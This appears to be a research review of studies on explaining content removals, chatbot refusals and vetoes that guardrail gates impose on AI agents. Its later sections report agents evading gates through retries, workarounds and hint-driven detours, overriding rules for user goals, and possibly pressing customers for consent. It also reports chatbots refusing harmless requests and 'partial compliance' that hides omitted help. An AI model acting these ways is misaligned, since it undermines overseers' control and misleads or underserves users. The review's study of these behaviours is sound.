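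Their data covered 412 million comments from the summer of 2022. Among people with no recent violations, those just below the cut-off averaged 13 comments over the next week, and a deletion reduced that number by 4.6. It also reduced the number of comments that Facebook then hid or deleted by 0.12, from an average of 0.23. After four weeks, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on how much people commented, but Facebook was still hiding or deleting 0.19 fewer comments per person.

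Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author. Authors received a warning only after a deletion, but the warning may not explain why deletion and hiding had different results. The hidden comments also had lower scores, and a deletion removes a comment for everyone. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, other participants also broke fewer rules after a deletion, although Facebook gave them no sign that it had removed anything. An explanation can't have caused that change, but having one less hostile comment to answer may have.

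Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, ran two randomised trials of silent filtering on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the second, the filter reduced views of offensive posts by 95%, but viewers did not reduce the amount of offensive content they wrote. This suggests that seeing less offensive content does little to change people's conduct in general, though the effect on Facebook was confined to single threads. The trials randomised viewers rather than authors, so they can't show how authors respond when a platform hides their posts without telling them.

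### Self-censorship, resistance and compliance

In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) asked which explanations of removals were associated with better behaviour. Most research on removals has treated them as all alike. The researchers collected 11.8 million Reddit messages from January 2021 to December 2025 in which a moderator explained a removal and named the user. The messages involved 9.3 million users. The researchers sorted them by sender and by the rule at issue, then gave users scores between 0 and 1 for three outcomes.

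Self-censorship is a steep fall in posting. The researchers counted a user's posts in equal periods before and after the removal, adding 1 to the earlier count for the removed post:

x = log(posts after / (posts before + 1))

self-censorship = 1 / (1 + e<sup>1.443(x + 1.846)</sup>)

The score passes one half when someone's posting drops below about 16% of its earlier level. Only about 5% of Reddit users have a drop that steep in an ordinary month. As written, the formula gives no value for people who stop posting, because zero has no logarithm.

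Resistance means continuing to break the rules. It depends on r, the rate at which moderators act against the user again:

r = further moderations / (later posts + further moderations)

resistance = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−20(r − 0.5)</sup>)

(The paper's equation has 0.2 in place of 20, but its text and results fit 20.) Compliance is then the absence of both:

compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

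Three invented users show how the scores work. Each had nine posts before the removal, besides the one they lost.

| What the user does next | Self-censorship | Resistance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts 10 times, no further moderation | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Posts once, no further moderation | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Posts 10 times, 5 further moderations | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

Moderators acted against the last user five more times, yet this user's compliance score is almost as high as the first user's. The resistance score stays near zero until r approaches one half, and here r is only a third. A high compliance score is therefore mostly a sign that someone kept posting, and a much weaker sign that they followed the rules.

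### Bots, moderator teams and individual moderators

Compliance was highest after messages from bots, which the researchers identified by usernames containing "bot" or "auto". On average, it was 0.078 higher than after messages from a moderator team's shared account and 0.045 higher than after messages from a moderator's personal account. Self-censorship was lowest after bot messages and highest after team messages.

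Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's message less personally because it seems to apply a rule rather than pass judgement. A team account is neither clearly human nor clearly automated, so users may feel they have nobody to appeal to. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers saw only what people posted, not what they thought of the message.

Bots also handled different cases. About 55% of their messages concerned account issues, such as an account that was too new or had too little karma (the points Reddit users earn when others like their posts), compared with 18% of team messages and 15% of personal ones. Someone with a new account may have written a good post and just need to wait.

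The self-censorship formula also favours newcomers. If a bot removes someone's first post, they have no earlier activity to decline from, so one later post is enough to keep their self-censorship score at 0.07.

The different mix of cases can't explain the whole result, because bots had an advantage in every category of violation, which was largest for harmful or illegal content. But cases within a category can also differ, since bots may catch only the obvious violations and leave the disputed ones to human moderators. An operator might reasonably conclude that an automated notice need not discourage users, but not that replacing human moderators with bots would raise compliance.

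Compliance also varied with the type of violation, averaging 0.88 after formatting violations and 0.77 after harmful or illegal content. Self-censorship and resistance were both highest after harmful or illegal content.

### Reasons help, but length may not

Zhou and colleagues studied wording with software that counts words of different kinds, such as words about causes or social relationships. They combined word types that tend to occur together into 32 dimensions and estimated how each was associated with the three outcomes. Across all messages, more causal reasoning was associated with less resistance (a slope of −0.23), and greater length with more resistance (0.27). Warm or positive wording was also associated with less resistance.

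The next table shows the slopes for resistance by type of violation. A negative slope means that more of the feature went with less resistance. The last column covers connecting words such as "and" or "but", which the researchers treat as a sign of reasoned explanation.

| Violation | Length | Causal reasoning | Logical connectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account issues | 0.19 | −0.29 | 0.34 |
| Low-quality content | 0.80 | −0.28 | 0.35 |
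| Formatting or structure | 0.52 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.90 | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| Off-topic or prohibited posts | 0.45 | −0.42 | 0.10 |
| Spam or scams | 0.53 | −0.16 | 0.04 |

Longer explanations were associated with more resistance for every type of violation, most strongly for harmful content. The paper's appendix describes these associations as slopes from a logistic model. If so, a one-point rise in the length score multiplies the odds of resistance by about 2.5 for harmful content but only 1.2 for account issues.

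The difference between those two slopes, 0.90 and 0.19, is less certain than it looks. The researchers tested 480 differences of this kind, of which about 24 would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone. After they corrected for this, 33 were still significant. The paper's main text presents the difference between 0.90 and 0.19 as significant, but the appendix shows that its corrected p-value was 0.103, above the 0.05 limit. The difference between low-quality content and account issues was well below the limit, at 0.005.

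Longer messages may not cause resistance, even where the two are clearly correlated. Moderators may write more when a case is serious or when the user has a history of trouble. Subreddits with many rules may also have longer standard messages and remove more posts. Fewer than 1,000 bot accounts sent 86% of the messages, so much of the wording must come from templates. Comparing wordings therefore partly means comparing communities. The length score also rises with long sentences and negative words, so it could partly reflect messages that are hard to read or full of prohibitions.

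Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoned explanations work only when the rule is clear and the user can correct the fault. The figures for connectives support this. Connectives were associated with less resistance after formatting violations and more after account issues, a difference that remained after statistical correction. This makes sense, since a user can add a missing tag to a title but can't make a new account older.

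The figures for causal reasoning don't fit this conclusion. Causal reasoning made almost no difference for formatting, the easiest fault to correct, and was associated with the largest drop in resistance for harmful content. None of the differences between violations in that column remained significant after the correction, so they may be due to chance. The data support a general link between causal reasoning and lower resistance more strongly than any claim about where it works best.

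Messages score higher on another dimension when they contain more exclamation marks and prosocial wording but fewer causal words. Higher scores were associated with less resistance, and the association was much stronger for harmful content (−1.05) than for account issues (−0.32), a difference that did survive. A moderator who wants to act on these results could try a short, friendly message that gives the reason in one sentence, though the study did not test such a message against a longer one.

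Messages that addressed the user directly and positively, with words such as "you", were associated with less self-censorship but more resistance, so users kept posting without necessarily following the rules. A platform that judged its notices only by how many users stayed active would have preferred this wording.

Everyone in the study received an explanation, so it can't show whether even the best explanation was better than a bare denial. The study also didn't assign senders or wordings at random. Most users were never moderated again. The median resistance score for every type of violation was 0.000045, which is the score the formula gives a user with no further moderation. The results on resistance therefore describe a small minority of users, and with millions of people in the data, even trivial differences can be statistically significant.

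### Compliance or undetected evasion

None of these studies can reliably tell a user who follows the rule from one who has learned to hide violations. They all measure rule-breaking by what moderators or software catch:

share of posts removed = share that break the rules × chance of detection

Suppose 20% of someone's posts break the rules and moderators catch 80% of those, so they remove 16% of the posts. If an explanation persuades the user to halve their violations, removals fall to 8%. Removals also fall to 8% if the user breaks the rules just as often but hides it well enough that moderators catch only 40% of violations. In the table of invented users, the person with no further moderation scores 0.93 for compliance whether they broke the rules less or hid it better.

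Zhou and colleagues say earlier research leaves it unclear whether continued posting reflects "genuine norm compliance or strategic circumvention". Their own compliance score doesn't settle the question. That would require checking posts that nobody removed, which Srinivasan and colleagues say they lacked the resources to do.

It is also unclear whether users respond to account rules by improving or merely by gaming them. About half of the messages in Zhou and colleagues' data concerned account issues. A user who learns that they need more karma can earn it with useful posts, or with jokes in a subreddit whose members upvote almost anything. Both meet the requirement, and neither breaks a rule that the researchers could have counted.

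Some of the evidence is harder to explain as evasion. The other participants in Facebook's short threads had received no warning, so they can't have learned from one how to avoid detection. The upvotes in Shan and Qiu's study come from ordinary users rather than moderators, and disguised spam probably wouldn't earn many, although a disguised insult can be popular.

Users can also learn to evade a rule without having it explained to them. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an earlier study by Chancellor and colleagues of what happened after Instagram banned 17 tags that people used to promote eating disorders. The posts stayed up, but searches for those tags returned nothing. Users invented variants of the tags, which became more common than the originals and led to more harmful content.

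## Experiments on people: how users take a chatbot's refusal

In the Reddit studies, moderators chose who received an explanation. Experiments avoid this source of bias by assigning explanations at random. In several experiments, people rated chatbot refusals with and without a reason. These ratings measure how people feel about a refusal, which may have little to do with whether they follow the rule next time.

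### Reasons and partial help

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) reported two early studies of chatbot refusals in *As an AI Language Model, I Cannot*. One covered requests the chatbot was technically unable to meet, and the other covered requests its policies restricted. They compared a brief refusal that gave no reason with factual, diverting and opinionated refusals. People found the brief refusal more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

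A diverting refusal offers the user something else, so its popularity doesn't show that people want reasons. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested reasons and help separately. Their 480 US participants each rated eight responses, which gave 3,840 ratings. Before each response, the participant read a question, such as "How do vaccines work?", and a motive for asking it. The motive was either innocent (a medical student's assignment) or malicious (a speech falsely claiming that vaccines are harmful). The chatbot then gave one of five prewritten responses:

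- a full answer
- a bare refusal, with no reason
- an explained refusal
- a redirection, which declined but offered related information
- partial compliance, which gave general information without actionable details and didn't mention that anything was missing

Half of the participants received full answers when their motive was innocent and one of the other responses when it was malicious. For the other half, it was the reverse. The study's regression results imply these average ratings on a seven-point scale:

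| Response | Satisfaction | Seemed transparent | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Adding a reason to a bare refusal raised satisfaction by 0.77 points, while giving partial help without a reason raised it by 2.04 points. The reason made the chatbot seem much more transparent, raising that rating by 1.53 points, but most people who received one were still unhappy with the refusal.

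Partial compliance scored slightly higher for transparency than an explained refusal, even though Zheng and colleagues had designed it to hide what was missing. People who don't notice an omission can't mark a response down for it, and they have no reason to look elsewhere or complain. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a design approach, but it doesn't meet the minimum in Claude's constitution, which is that a model should tell users what it can't help with. A chatbot could instead give the general information and say that it was leaving out the details. The study did not test such a response, so it's unclear how much less satisfied users would be with it.

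Participants were more satisfied with an explained refusal than with a bare one, and the difference was about the same whether their motives were innocent (0.78 points) or malicious (0.74 points). The paper says that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals, but its coefficients for satisfaction with bare refusals add up to the opposite result. On that measure, people with malicious motives were about 0.7 points more satisfied than those with innocent ones, perhaps because they had expected a refusal.

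Even participants given a malicious motive rated a full answer as more ethically appropriate than any kind of refusal, so their ratings are a poor guide to when a chatbot should refuse. The participants were also only playing a part, and a chatbot could normally answer the questions used. The results therefore apply more to needless refusals than to refusals of dangerous requests.

### Rare and frequent refusals

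In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a reason for a refusal still helps when refusals are frequent. The 599 US participants each read 18 general-knowledge questions, on topics such as health and law, and rated an AI system's prewritten response to each.

One group received nine correct answers and nine wrong ones. In the other four groups, the AI refused to answer either two or four of the questions, and gave equal numbers of correct and wrong answers to the rest. Two of these groups saw only "I'm unable to answer that question" or a close variant. The other two also saw a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

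People rated their satisfaction with each refusal from 1 to 5:

| Refusals in 18 responses | No reason | With a reason | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.18 |

The increase was statistically significant only when refusals were rare. When refusals came without a reason, their frequency made no difference, though ratings were already near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall.

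People may have tired of the refusals or of their wording, and the study can't separate the two. Those who saw four explained refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice, and a repeated phrase can look automatic. The difference in frequency was also small, since "frequent" meant four refusals in 18 responses (22%) and "rare" meant two (11%).

Even when giving a reason helped, it had little effect on satisfaction over the whole session. A gain of 0.68 on two responses out of 18 adds about 0.08 to a person's average satisfaction. The group with rare, explained refusals averaged 3.21 over all 18 responses, compared with 3.38 for the group that saw no refusals. Ratings of the AI system as a whole did not differ significantly between the five groups.

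One result suggests that reasons may still have some value when refusals are frequent. At the end of the session, people who had seen explained refusals viewed AI refusals in general less negatively, and this benefit did not clearly depend on how many refusals they had seen. Nahar and colleagues describe this part of the study as exploratory.

They also measured how much each person disliked uncertainty and wanted definite answers. People who scored high on this trait rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the systems that did, and they were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

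### Wrong answers preferred to refusals

In all four groups that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with correct answers, then wrong answers, then refusals. Satisfaction averaged roughly 1.6 points higher for wrong answers than for refusals, even though people rated the wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones.

The average accuracy rating for wrong answers works out at about 3.1 out of 5, so many people probably thought the answers were at least partly right. The ratings therefore don't show that people knowingly preferred a falsehood. People also never had to choose between a wrong answer and a refusal, because they never saw both for the same question. Still, a developer that trained a chatbot on ratings like these could teach it to guess when it should instead admit that it doesn't know.

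Nahar and colleagues found no sign that a system gains credibility by sometimes refusing, even though refusals could suggest that it answers only when it is sure. People rated its answers as no more accurate than those of the system that never refused.

All of these refusals were for lack of knowledge, not for safety. Nobody had broken a rule or asked for anything dangerous, so people could not use the reason to correct their request or get around the refusal. When a gate blocks a request, the person may be able to act on the reason. For example, "Please confirm the new limit" is useful to a customer each time it appears. The finding that reasons stop helping when refusals are frequent may not apply to such reasons.

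A safety refusal also differs because it can imply something about the person who asked.

### Reasons that blame the user

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, examined the reasons that chatbots give when they refuse harmful requests. They sent 200 such requests to 16 models and used another model to classify the 3,200 responses, after checking its labels against human ones on a sample of 100. About 77% of the responses were refusals, which gave these reasons:

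| Reason given | Share of refusals | Where it places the responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% | The user |
| None | 23% | Unstated |
| The model's rules don't allow it | 6% | The developer |
| The model is unable to do it | 1% | The model |

These refusals therefore almost never gave the type of reason that Nahar and colleagues tested. Most of the models cited a problem with the request instead. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 this had fallen to 0–4%. Across all the models, 55% of refusals offered help with something else, and 39% went on to provide a safer alternative.

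A moral objection is often fair when someone asks for help with a violent crime, but it's harder to defend when the person asking is at risk. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude, yet Li and colleagues found that in about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm, the model presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong. They studied only the models' text, so they can't say how users would have reacted.

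In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal themselves, and most of the example refusals the researchers showed participants came from online complaints. The study can therefore show how a refusal may hurt someone, but not how often this happens.

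Several interviewees described a chatbot that had misunderstood their purpose. One had told the chatbot that alcohol made them more tired than when they were young. It replied that it could not give medical advice and told them to see a doctor. The user had only been talking about getting older. They no longer felt that the chatbot was on their side and began to worry about what would happen to the information. They also found the advice patronising, since they already knew they could see a doctor.

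Another user had been thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual when the chatbot said it could not break curses. The user hadn't asked it to and found the reply insulting. A third said blunt refusals made them feel ashamed, as if they had brought up something improper.

These refusals gave or at least hinted at a reason, but the reason applied to a request the user hadn't made. A wrong reason can hurt more than a missing one because it shows users how the system classified them. It may also be more useful for contesting the decision, since users can see exactly what the chatbot got wrong, though in an ordinary chat there may be nobody to report it to.

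### What users asked for instead

Some of the users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused. One suggested that it could restate the request as it understood it and check whether this was right. Unlike a reason given after a refusal, a question lets the user supply the missing fact before the chatbot decides. The professionals described a similar practice. One said that if a client asked where to find methamphetamine, a clinician would ask what they hoped to get from it. The client might, for example, have a landlord who would accept the drug instead of rent.

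A clarifying question has a weakness as a safeguard because a person with a harmful purpose can lie. The users recognised that chatbots need protection against such people. A question would be most useful when the answer affects what help is appropriate, and least when the requested information would be dangerous no matter who had it. Tang and colleagues recorded what people wanted and did not test whether clarifying questions worked.

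Users also preferred refusals attributed to the system's limits rather than to their own conduct. One user praised the companion app Replika for saying that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. This is kinder than a moral objection, but it would mislead users if the app had refused because of a rule. In that case, "I have a rule against discussing this" would be accurate without accusing the user.

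The interviews also give a reason to doubt the high ratings for partial compliance. One regular user said that gentle redirections can feel kinder to newcomers, but over time become "camouflage" that makes it hard to tell what is going on. This user had come to prefer blunt refusals because they were easy to recognise. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment saw each kind of refusal only once, so they had little chance to become suspicious of partial compliance in this way.

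The interviews contain a little evidence about what people did next. One user came to accept that a chatbot was right to tell them to seek help. Another switched to a different company's chatbot after ChatGPT refused, and found that it could offer at least some guidance. A company that counted only its own conversations might wrongly conclude that this second user had complied.

### Explanations and perceived fairness

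Refusals by lenders also raise the question of whether an explanation makes a decision seem fairer. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, showed 58 people two loan applications that software had turned down. One group saw only the factors the software had used, such as the applicant's income, credit history and gender. A second group also saw these factors ranked by importance. A third saw all of this, plus three changes that would each have led to approval.

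Average ratings on a five-point scale rose with the amount of information:

| What people saw | Fairness of the explanation | Fairness of the procedure | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts used | 2.79 | 3.28 | 2.92 |
| Facts and ranking | 3.33 | 3.40 | 3.39 |
| Facts, ranking and changes | 3.92 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

On procedural fairness, only the first and third groups differed significantly, and the difference weakened after the researchers adjusted for participants' gender. The study was a small pilot, and the researchers urged great caution about its numbers. No group received a bare denial, and participants judged someone else's refusal. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, lists a larger experiment by Binns and colleagues with 409 people, which covered loans, promotions and frozen accounts. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, that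 experiment compared styles of explanation without varying the amount of information.

The same software made the decisions in all three groups of the pilot, so the procedure was no fairer in the group that rated it highest. An institution could raise its fairness ratings by explaining its decisions better, without changing a bad rule.

The explanations also gave people grounds for criticism. Most participants objected to the use of gender, and one called it "borderline illegal", even though it was the least important factor in the model. An institution that cared only about its ratings would have a reason to leave gender off the list. Schoeffer and colleagues also cite a finding by Lee and others that some people see an algorithm as less fair once they understand it, because it conflicts with their own idea of fairness.

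### Empty reasons

If people mainly want to feel that someone has given them a reason, a placebic explanation might satisfy them. Psychologists use this term for a statement that has the form of an explanation but adds no information, as when a bank says "We blocked this change because it did not pass our checks". US lenders are not allowed to give a reason this vague when they deny credit.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews earlier experiments on empty explanations, which had mixed results. Langer and others found that people would accept an uninformative excuse if the inconvenience was small. Eiband and others tested a system that recommended healthy choices and found that empty explanations raised trust in it as much as real ones did. But when Nourani and others used images to explain how software had classified a picture, people's confidence depended on whether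 the explanation was meaningful.

Whether a reason seems to come from a person or a machine may matter too. Lee and others found that, in decisions to remove content, an empty explanation made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. Bingjie Liu found that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human. An empty reason may therefore help an automated gate less than it would a human official.

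Shymanski and colleagues then ran an experiment that measured what people learned as well as how they felt. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for fictional people to start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the correct answer after each. One group saw only the answer, another also received an empty explanation, and the third also received a real explanation of why that age was best. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without help, with a cash bonus for accuracy.

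People found the empty and real explanations equally satisfying, but those given real explanations made smaller errors on the test and earned larger bonuses than those given empty ones. The real-explanation group also earned larger bonuses than people given only the answer (p = 0.04), but the difference in errors between these two groups missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.07). Empty explanations produced no significant improvement over the answer alone.

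This is useful evidence for operators because participants had to apply a rule to new cases after someone had explained old ones, which resembles the task of complying next time. An operator that chose between the two messages by user satisfaction could have picked the empty one and lost the benefit. However, nobody in the experiment had been refused anything or had a reason to get around the rule. Someone who has just been refused a loan may read an explanation less patiently, or look for a way around the rule.

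### From ratings to corrections and appeals

Participants in the chatbot experiments couldn't respond to what they read by rephrasing a question or correcting a misunderstanding, because Zheng and colleagues used single exchanges and Nahar and colleagues showed prewritten responses. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives for refusing may affect whether users change their behaviour, distrust the model or reword the request, but they did not test this.

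High satisfaction could even harm users who have good grounds to appeal. Lee and others found that an empty explanation made human moderators seem less biased. If a moderator wrongly removed a user's post, the user might then see less reason to appeal. The platform would receive fewer complaints and might conclude that its explanations were working, even though the mistake had not been corrected.

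## Experiments on AI agents: what happens when a blocked agent is told why

An AI agent can respond to a veto within seconds, so researchers can count what it does next instead of asking for its reaction. Researchers can also give an agent the same task twice and change only the message it receives after a veto. In the experiments so far, agents that received a reason repeated themselves less and recovered more of their blocked actions. The evidence on whether reasons also help agents get around a rule is weaker and more mixed.

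### From a veto to another attempt

The experiments all use some version of the same loop:

1. The agent reads the conversation and proposes a tool call.
2. The gate checks the call before any software carries it out.
3. If the gate allows the call, the software runs it and returns the result.
4. If the gate blocks the call, the agent receives a message in place of the result.
5. The agent reads the message along with the rest of the conversation, then tries again or stops.

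In the bank example, an agent that receives a denial with no reason might repeat the call, change the amount, look for another tool, or tell the customer that the increase is impossible. None of these would help if the customer just needed to confirm the new limit.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing the software around a model, warns that a bare "denied" encourages the model to retry or look for workarounds. It recommends that every message about a block name who or what refused and state that the action did not happen. It leaves open whether models will still try the same action in another form.

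### A bare denial against a rule and a hint

Sankar and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, on 278 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Another model played the customer. Each model did every task once without a gate, once with a gate that returned only a denial, and once with a gate that returned the failed rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". There were 1,390 runs under each condition.

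| | Bare denial | Rule and hint | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 | |
| Distinct actions blocked | 620 | 526 | |
| Recoveries | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) | 0.02 |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% | 0.13 |
| Runs flagged for breaking the wider policy | 5.6% | 6.5% | 0.30 |

Agents repeated the same call and were vetoed again after 30% of bare denials, compared with 22% of vetoes that came with feedback. Agents that received feedback also met the missing requirement more often, and this increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit lasted only for the current task.

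Even with feedback, agents never recovered about nine in ten of their blocked actions. This looks worse than it is, because many of those actions had no acceptable version. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 policy vetoes from both gates by what would have fixed them:

| What the agent needed | Vetoes |
|---|---|
| One of its own tools (most had tried to use the customer's phone) | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
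| Different values in the call | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy rules the action out | 153 |

In 344 cases (21%), the agent should have dropped the action. An operator that judged its feedback only by recoveries would give the agent no credit for dropping it.

The two-point rise in completed tasks could be due to chance, and recoveries explain only part of it. Two points across 1,390 runs is about 28 tasks, but only ten more runs had both a recovery and a completed task (35 with feedback and 25 without). Feedback produced more recoveries, but agents completed the task in about three-quarters of the runs with a recovery, with or without feedback.

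The effect of feedback also differed between models. The smallest made five recoveries with or without feedback, and it repeated blocked calls just as often. The largest went from three recoveries to ten with feedback, but it completed fewer tasks (71.2%, down from 75.9%). Feedback can't explain most of that drop. Of the 43 tasks that this model completed only with the bare-denial gate, 35 had no veto in the run with feedback, so the agent had no feedback to read. The simulated customer may just have answered differently. Some of the other models' gains could also be luck, since each model did each task only once per condition.

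Without a gate, agents completed 72.7% of tasks. The gate with bare denials lowered this by 3.8 points, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The gate with feedback lowered it by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which used the same set of customer-service tasks, also found that enforcement preserved task success and improved compliance in the runs where the gate blocked something.

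Sankar and colleagues also measured how often their software could find a corrected call that the policy would allow. It found one for 88 of the 252 vetoes that different values could fix, typically in about two milliseconds. The search ran after the experiment, so the agents never saw its suggestions. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction by itself, and it completed the task in 16 of those 22. Agents completed the task in 7 of the other 66 cases. This suggests that the corrections were useful, although an agent that could find one unaided was probably also more likely to finish the task.

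The feedback combined a rule with a hint, so the experiment can't show which helped. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) compared messages on another task. Its agents used a search tool that refused to return results for questions its documents couldn't answer, and the right response was to give no answer. Two of the agents did this 79.5% of the time after a bare refusal, almost exactly as often as after an empty list of results. An explanation raised the rate to 83.7%, and a direct instruction raised it to 92.5%.

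An instruction worked better than a reason for these two agents. A third agent, Search-R1, almost never gave up after a refusal and searched more instead. In 72% of the runs it then got wrong, its reasoning mentioned a finding it had never seen.

### Signs of evasion

Sankar and colleagues' gate let no forbidden calls through with either message, so that count can't show whether giving reasons teaches evasion. Agents could still have gamed the gate's checks, because it enforced only part of each company's written policy.

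To look for such cases, the researchers had the largest Qwen model read each run and flag any completed call that broke the written policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without a gate, 5.6% with bare denials and 6.5% with feedback. The rate was higher with feedback than with bare denials, as would be expected if reasons had shown agents how to satisfy the gate while ignoring the rest of the policy.

The difference is 88 flagged runs instead of 75. A simple estimate that treats the runs as independent puts the true rate with feedback between 0.8 points lower and 2.8 points higher than without it. Feedback might therefore have slightly reduced wider violations or increased them by half.

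A larger experiment would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't fix the problems with the judge, which was one of the models under test and graded its own runs. The judge also read the dialogue without some of the records the gate used. For example, it flagged 18 cases in which an agent switched on roaming, although the phone company's records showed the customer was abroad.

The researchers' breakdown of individual flagged calls gives a better idea of what changed:

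| Why the judge flagged the call | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| It doubted a consent that the gate had on record | 33 | 38 |
| It lacked facts that the gate had checked | 15 | 22 |
| The call concerned something the gate had no rule for | 35 | 34 |
| The call only read data | 2 | 3 |

Calls flagged for breaking the policy in ways the gate's rules didn't cover stayed about the same, though they should have become more common if the agent had learned what the rules didn't cover. More than half of the net increase in flagged calls came from cases where the judge lacked facts, which are poor evidence of evasion.

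The five extra disputes about consent are harder to dismiss. An agent that learns it needs a confirmation could rush the customer into giving one, or ask for approval of something vaguer than what it then does. Sankar and colleagues prevented crude cheating by not letting the agent record a confirmation itself. But another model simulated the confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded approvals wrongly, for example by leaving out the customer's limit on the payment. The extra disputes could therefore reflect the agents' conduct, mistakes by the simulated screen or the judge, or chance.

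Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that advice can backfire. In *From Denial to Detour*, they found that recovery hints can lead agents to do what a denial should prevent.

Open defiance seems to be rarer. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests when agents should ask before acting. In 268 valid runs that included a denial, no model then took the denied action. With that many runs, the true rate is probably below 1.4%, though it could be as high as 6.6% for a single family of models.

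*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) studies agents that keep working when something blocks their way. In nearly all of the violations, the agent had already seen the rule, and the reason agents most often gave for overriding it was the user's goal. Most of these violations were therefore probably not caused by ignorance of the rule, so explaining it more clearly might not have prevented them.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, compared written rules with enforced ones. In their simulated science tasks, an agent had to select a thermometer before selecting the object it was testing, and the wrong order could end the task at once. About 70% of runs broke a rule, whether or not the agent had the rules in writing. None did when a gate enforced the same rules. In a test with another model, the agent's score improved most when the gate both blocked the action and returned the rule. The gate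 prevented violations, and seeing the rule helped the agent find something useful to do instead.

### When the reason is meaningless or reversed

If agents use the content of a reason, replacing it with nonsense should change what they do. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Their gate used a model to predict the consequences of each proposed action. If the predicted risk was too high, the gate blocked the action and returned an explanation, the relevant policy and advice on what to do. The agent then revised its proposal, and the gate checked it again.

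The researchers illustrate the changes with an agent about to publish a report containing personal details. The real feedback would be an instruction to remove those details first. In the irrelevant version, the agent might read, "This workspace contains several folders and documents." Other versions left the explanation empty, garbled its key words or filled it with text of similar length. The inverted version indicated that the agent could go ahead.

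The tasks were digital workflows with limits on which tools, files and information the agent could use. The safety score starts at 100 and falls when the agent crosses those limits. The completion score, also out of 100, gives partial credit for unfinished work. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B:

| Feedback after a veto | Gate's verdicts | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictive gate | None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
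| Real reason | Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | Normal | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted reason | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.46 points and lowered the completion score by 10.49. Much of the safety gain could be chance, because the same agent without the predictive gate had safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three sets of runs, a spread of two points with nothing changed. Its completion scores in those runs were within 1.2 points of one another, so the 10.49-point drop is much harder to attribute to chance.

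The agent therefore seems to have used the real reasons, at least to find a way to do the task that the gate would accept. It didn't need them to score well on safety, because the veto had already stopped the risky action. An agent that gets less done also has fewer chances to cross a limit. The irrelevant version left out the policy and the advice as well as the explanation, so the experiment can't show which omission mattered most.

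Zhao and colleagues put more weight on the safety score. They conclude that agents don't faithfully use the content of predictions, since the safety gains can persist without it. That is a fair warning against taking a better safety score as proof that an agent understood the gate, but it leaves out the clearest effect of the real reasons, which was to help the agent finish its work.

The inverted result is the most dramatic, but it is little evidence of how agents read the gate's text, because the researchers reversed the gate's verdicts along with the text. The gate then blocked actions it had predicted were safe and allowed those it had predicted were risky. Most steps in an ordinary task are harmless, so the agent could hardly begin. The safety score of 90.1 mainly reflects how little the agent did. Under the same condition, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for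 completion.

The effect of meaningless text varied among the other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it also raised safety and reduced completion. With Gemini, it reduced both, so Gemini may have relied on the real reasons both to stay within the limits and to finish the task. Operators can't assume that a message that works for one model will work the same way for another.

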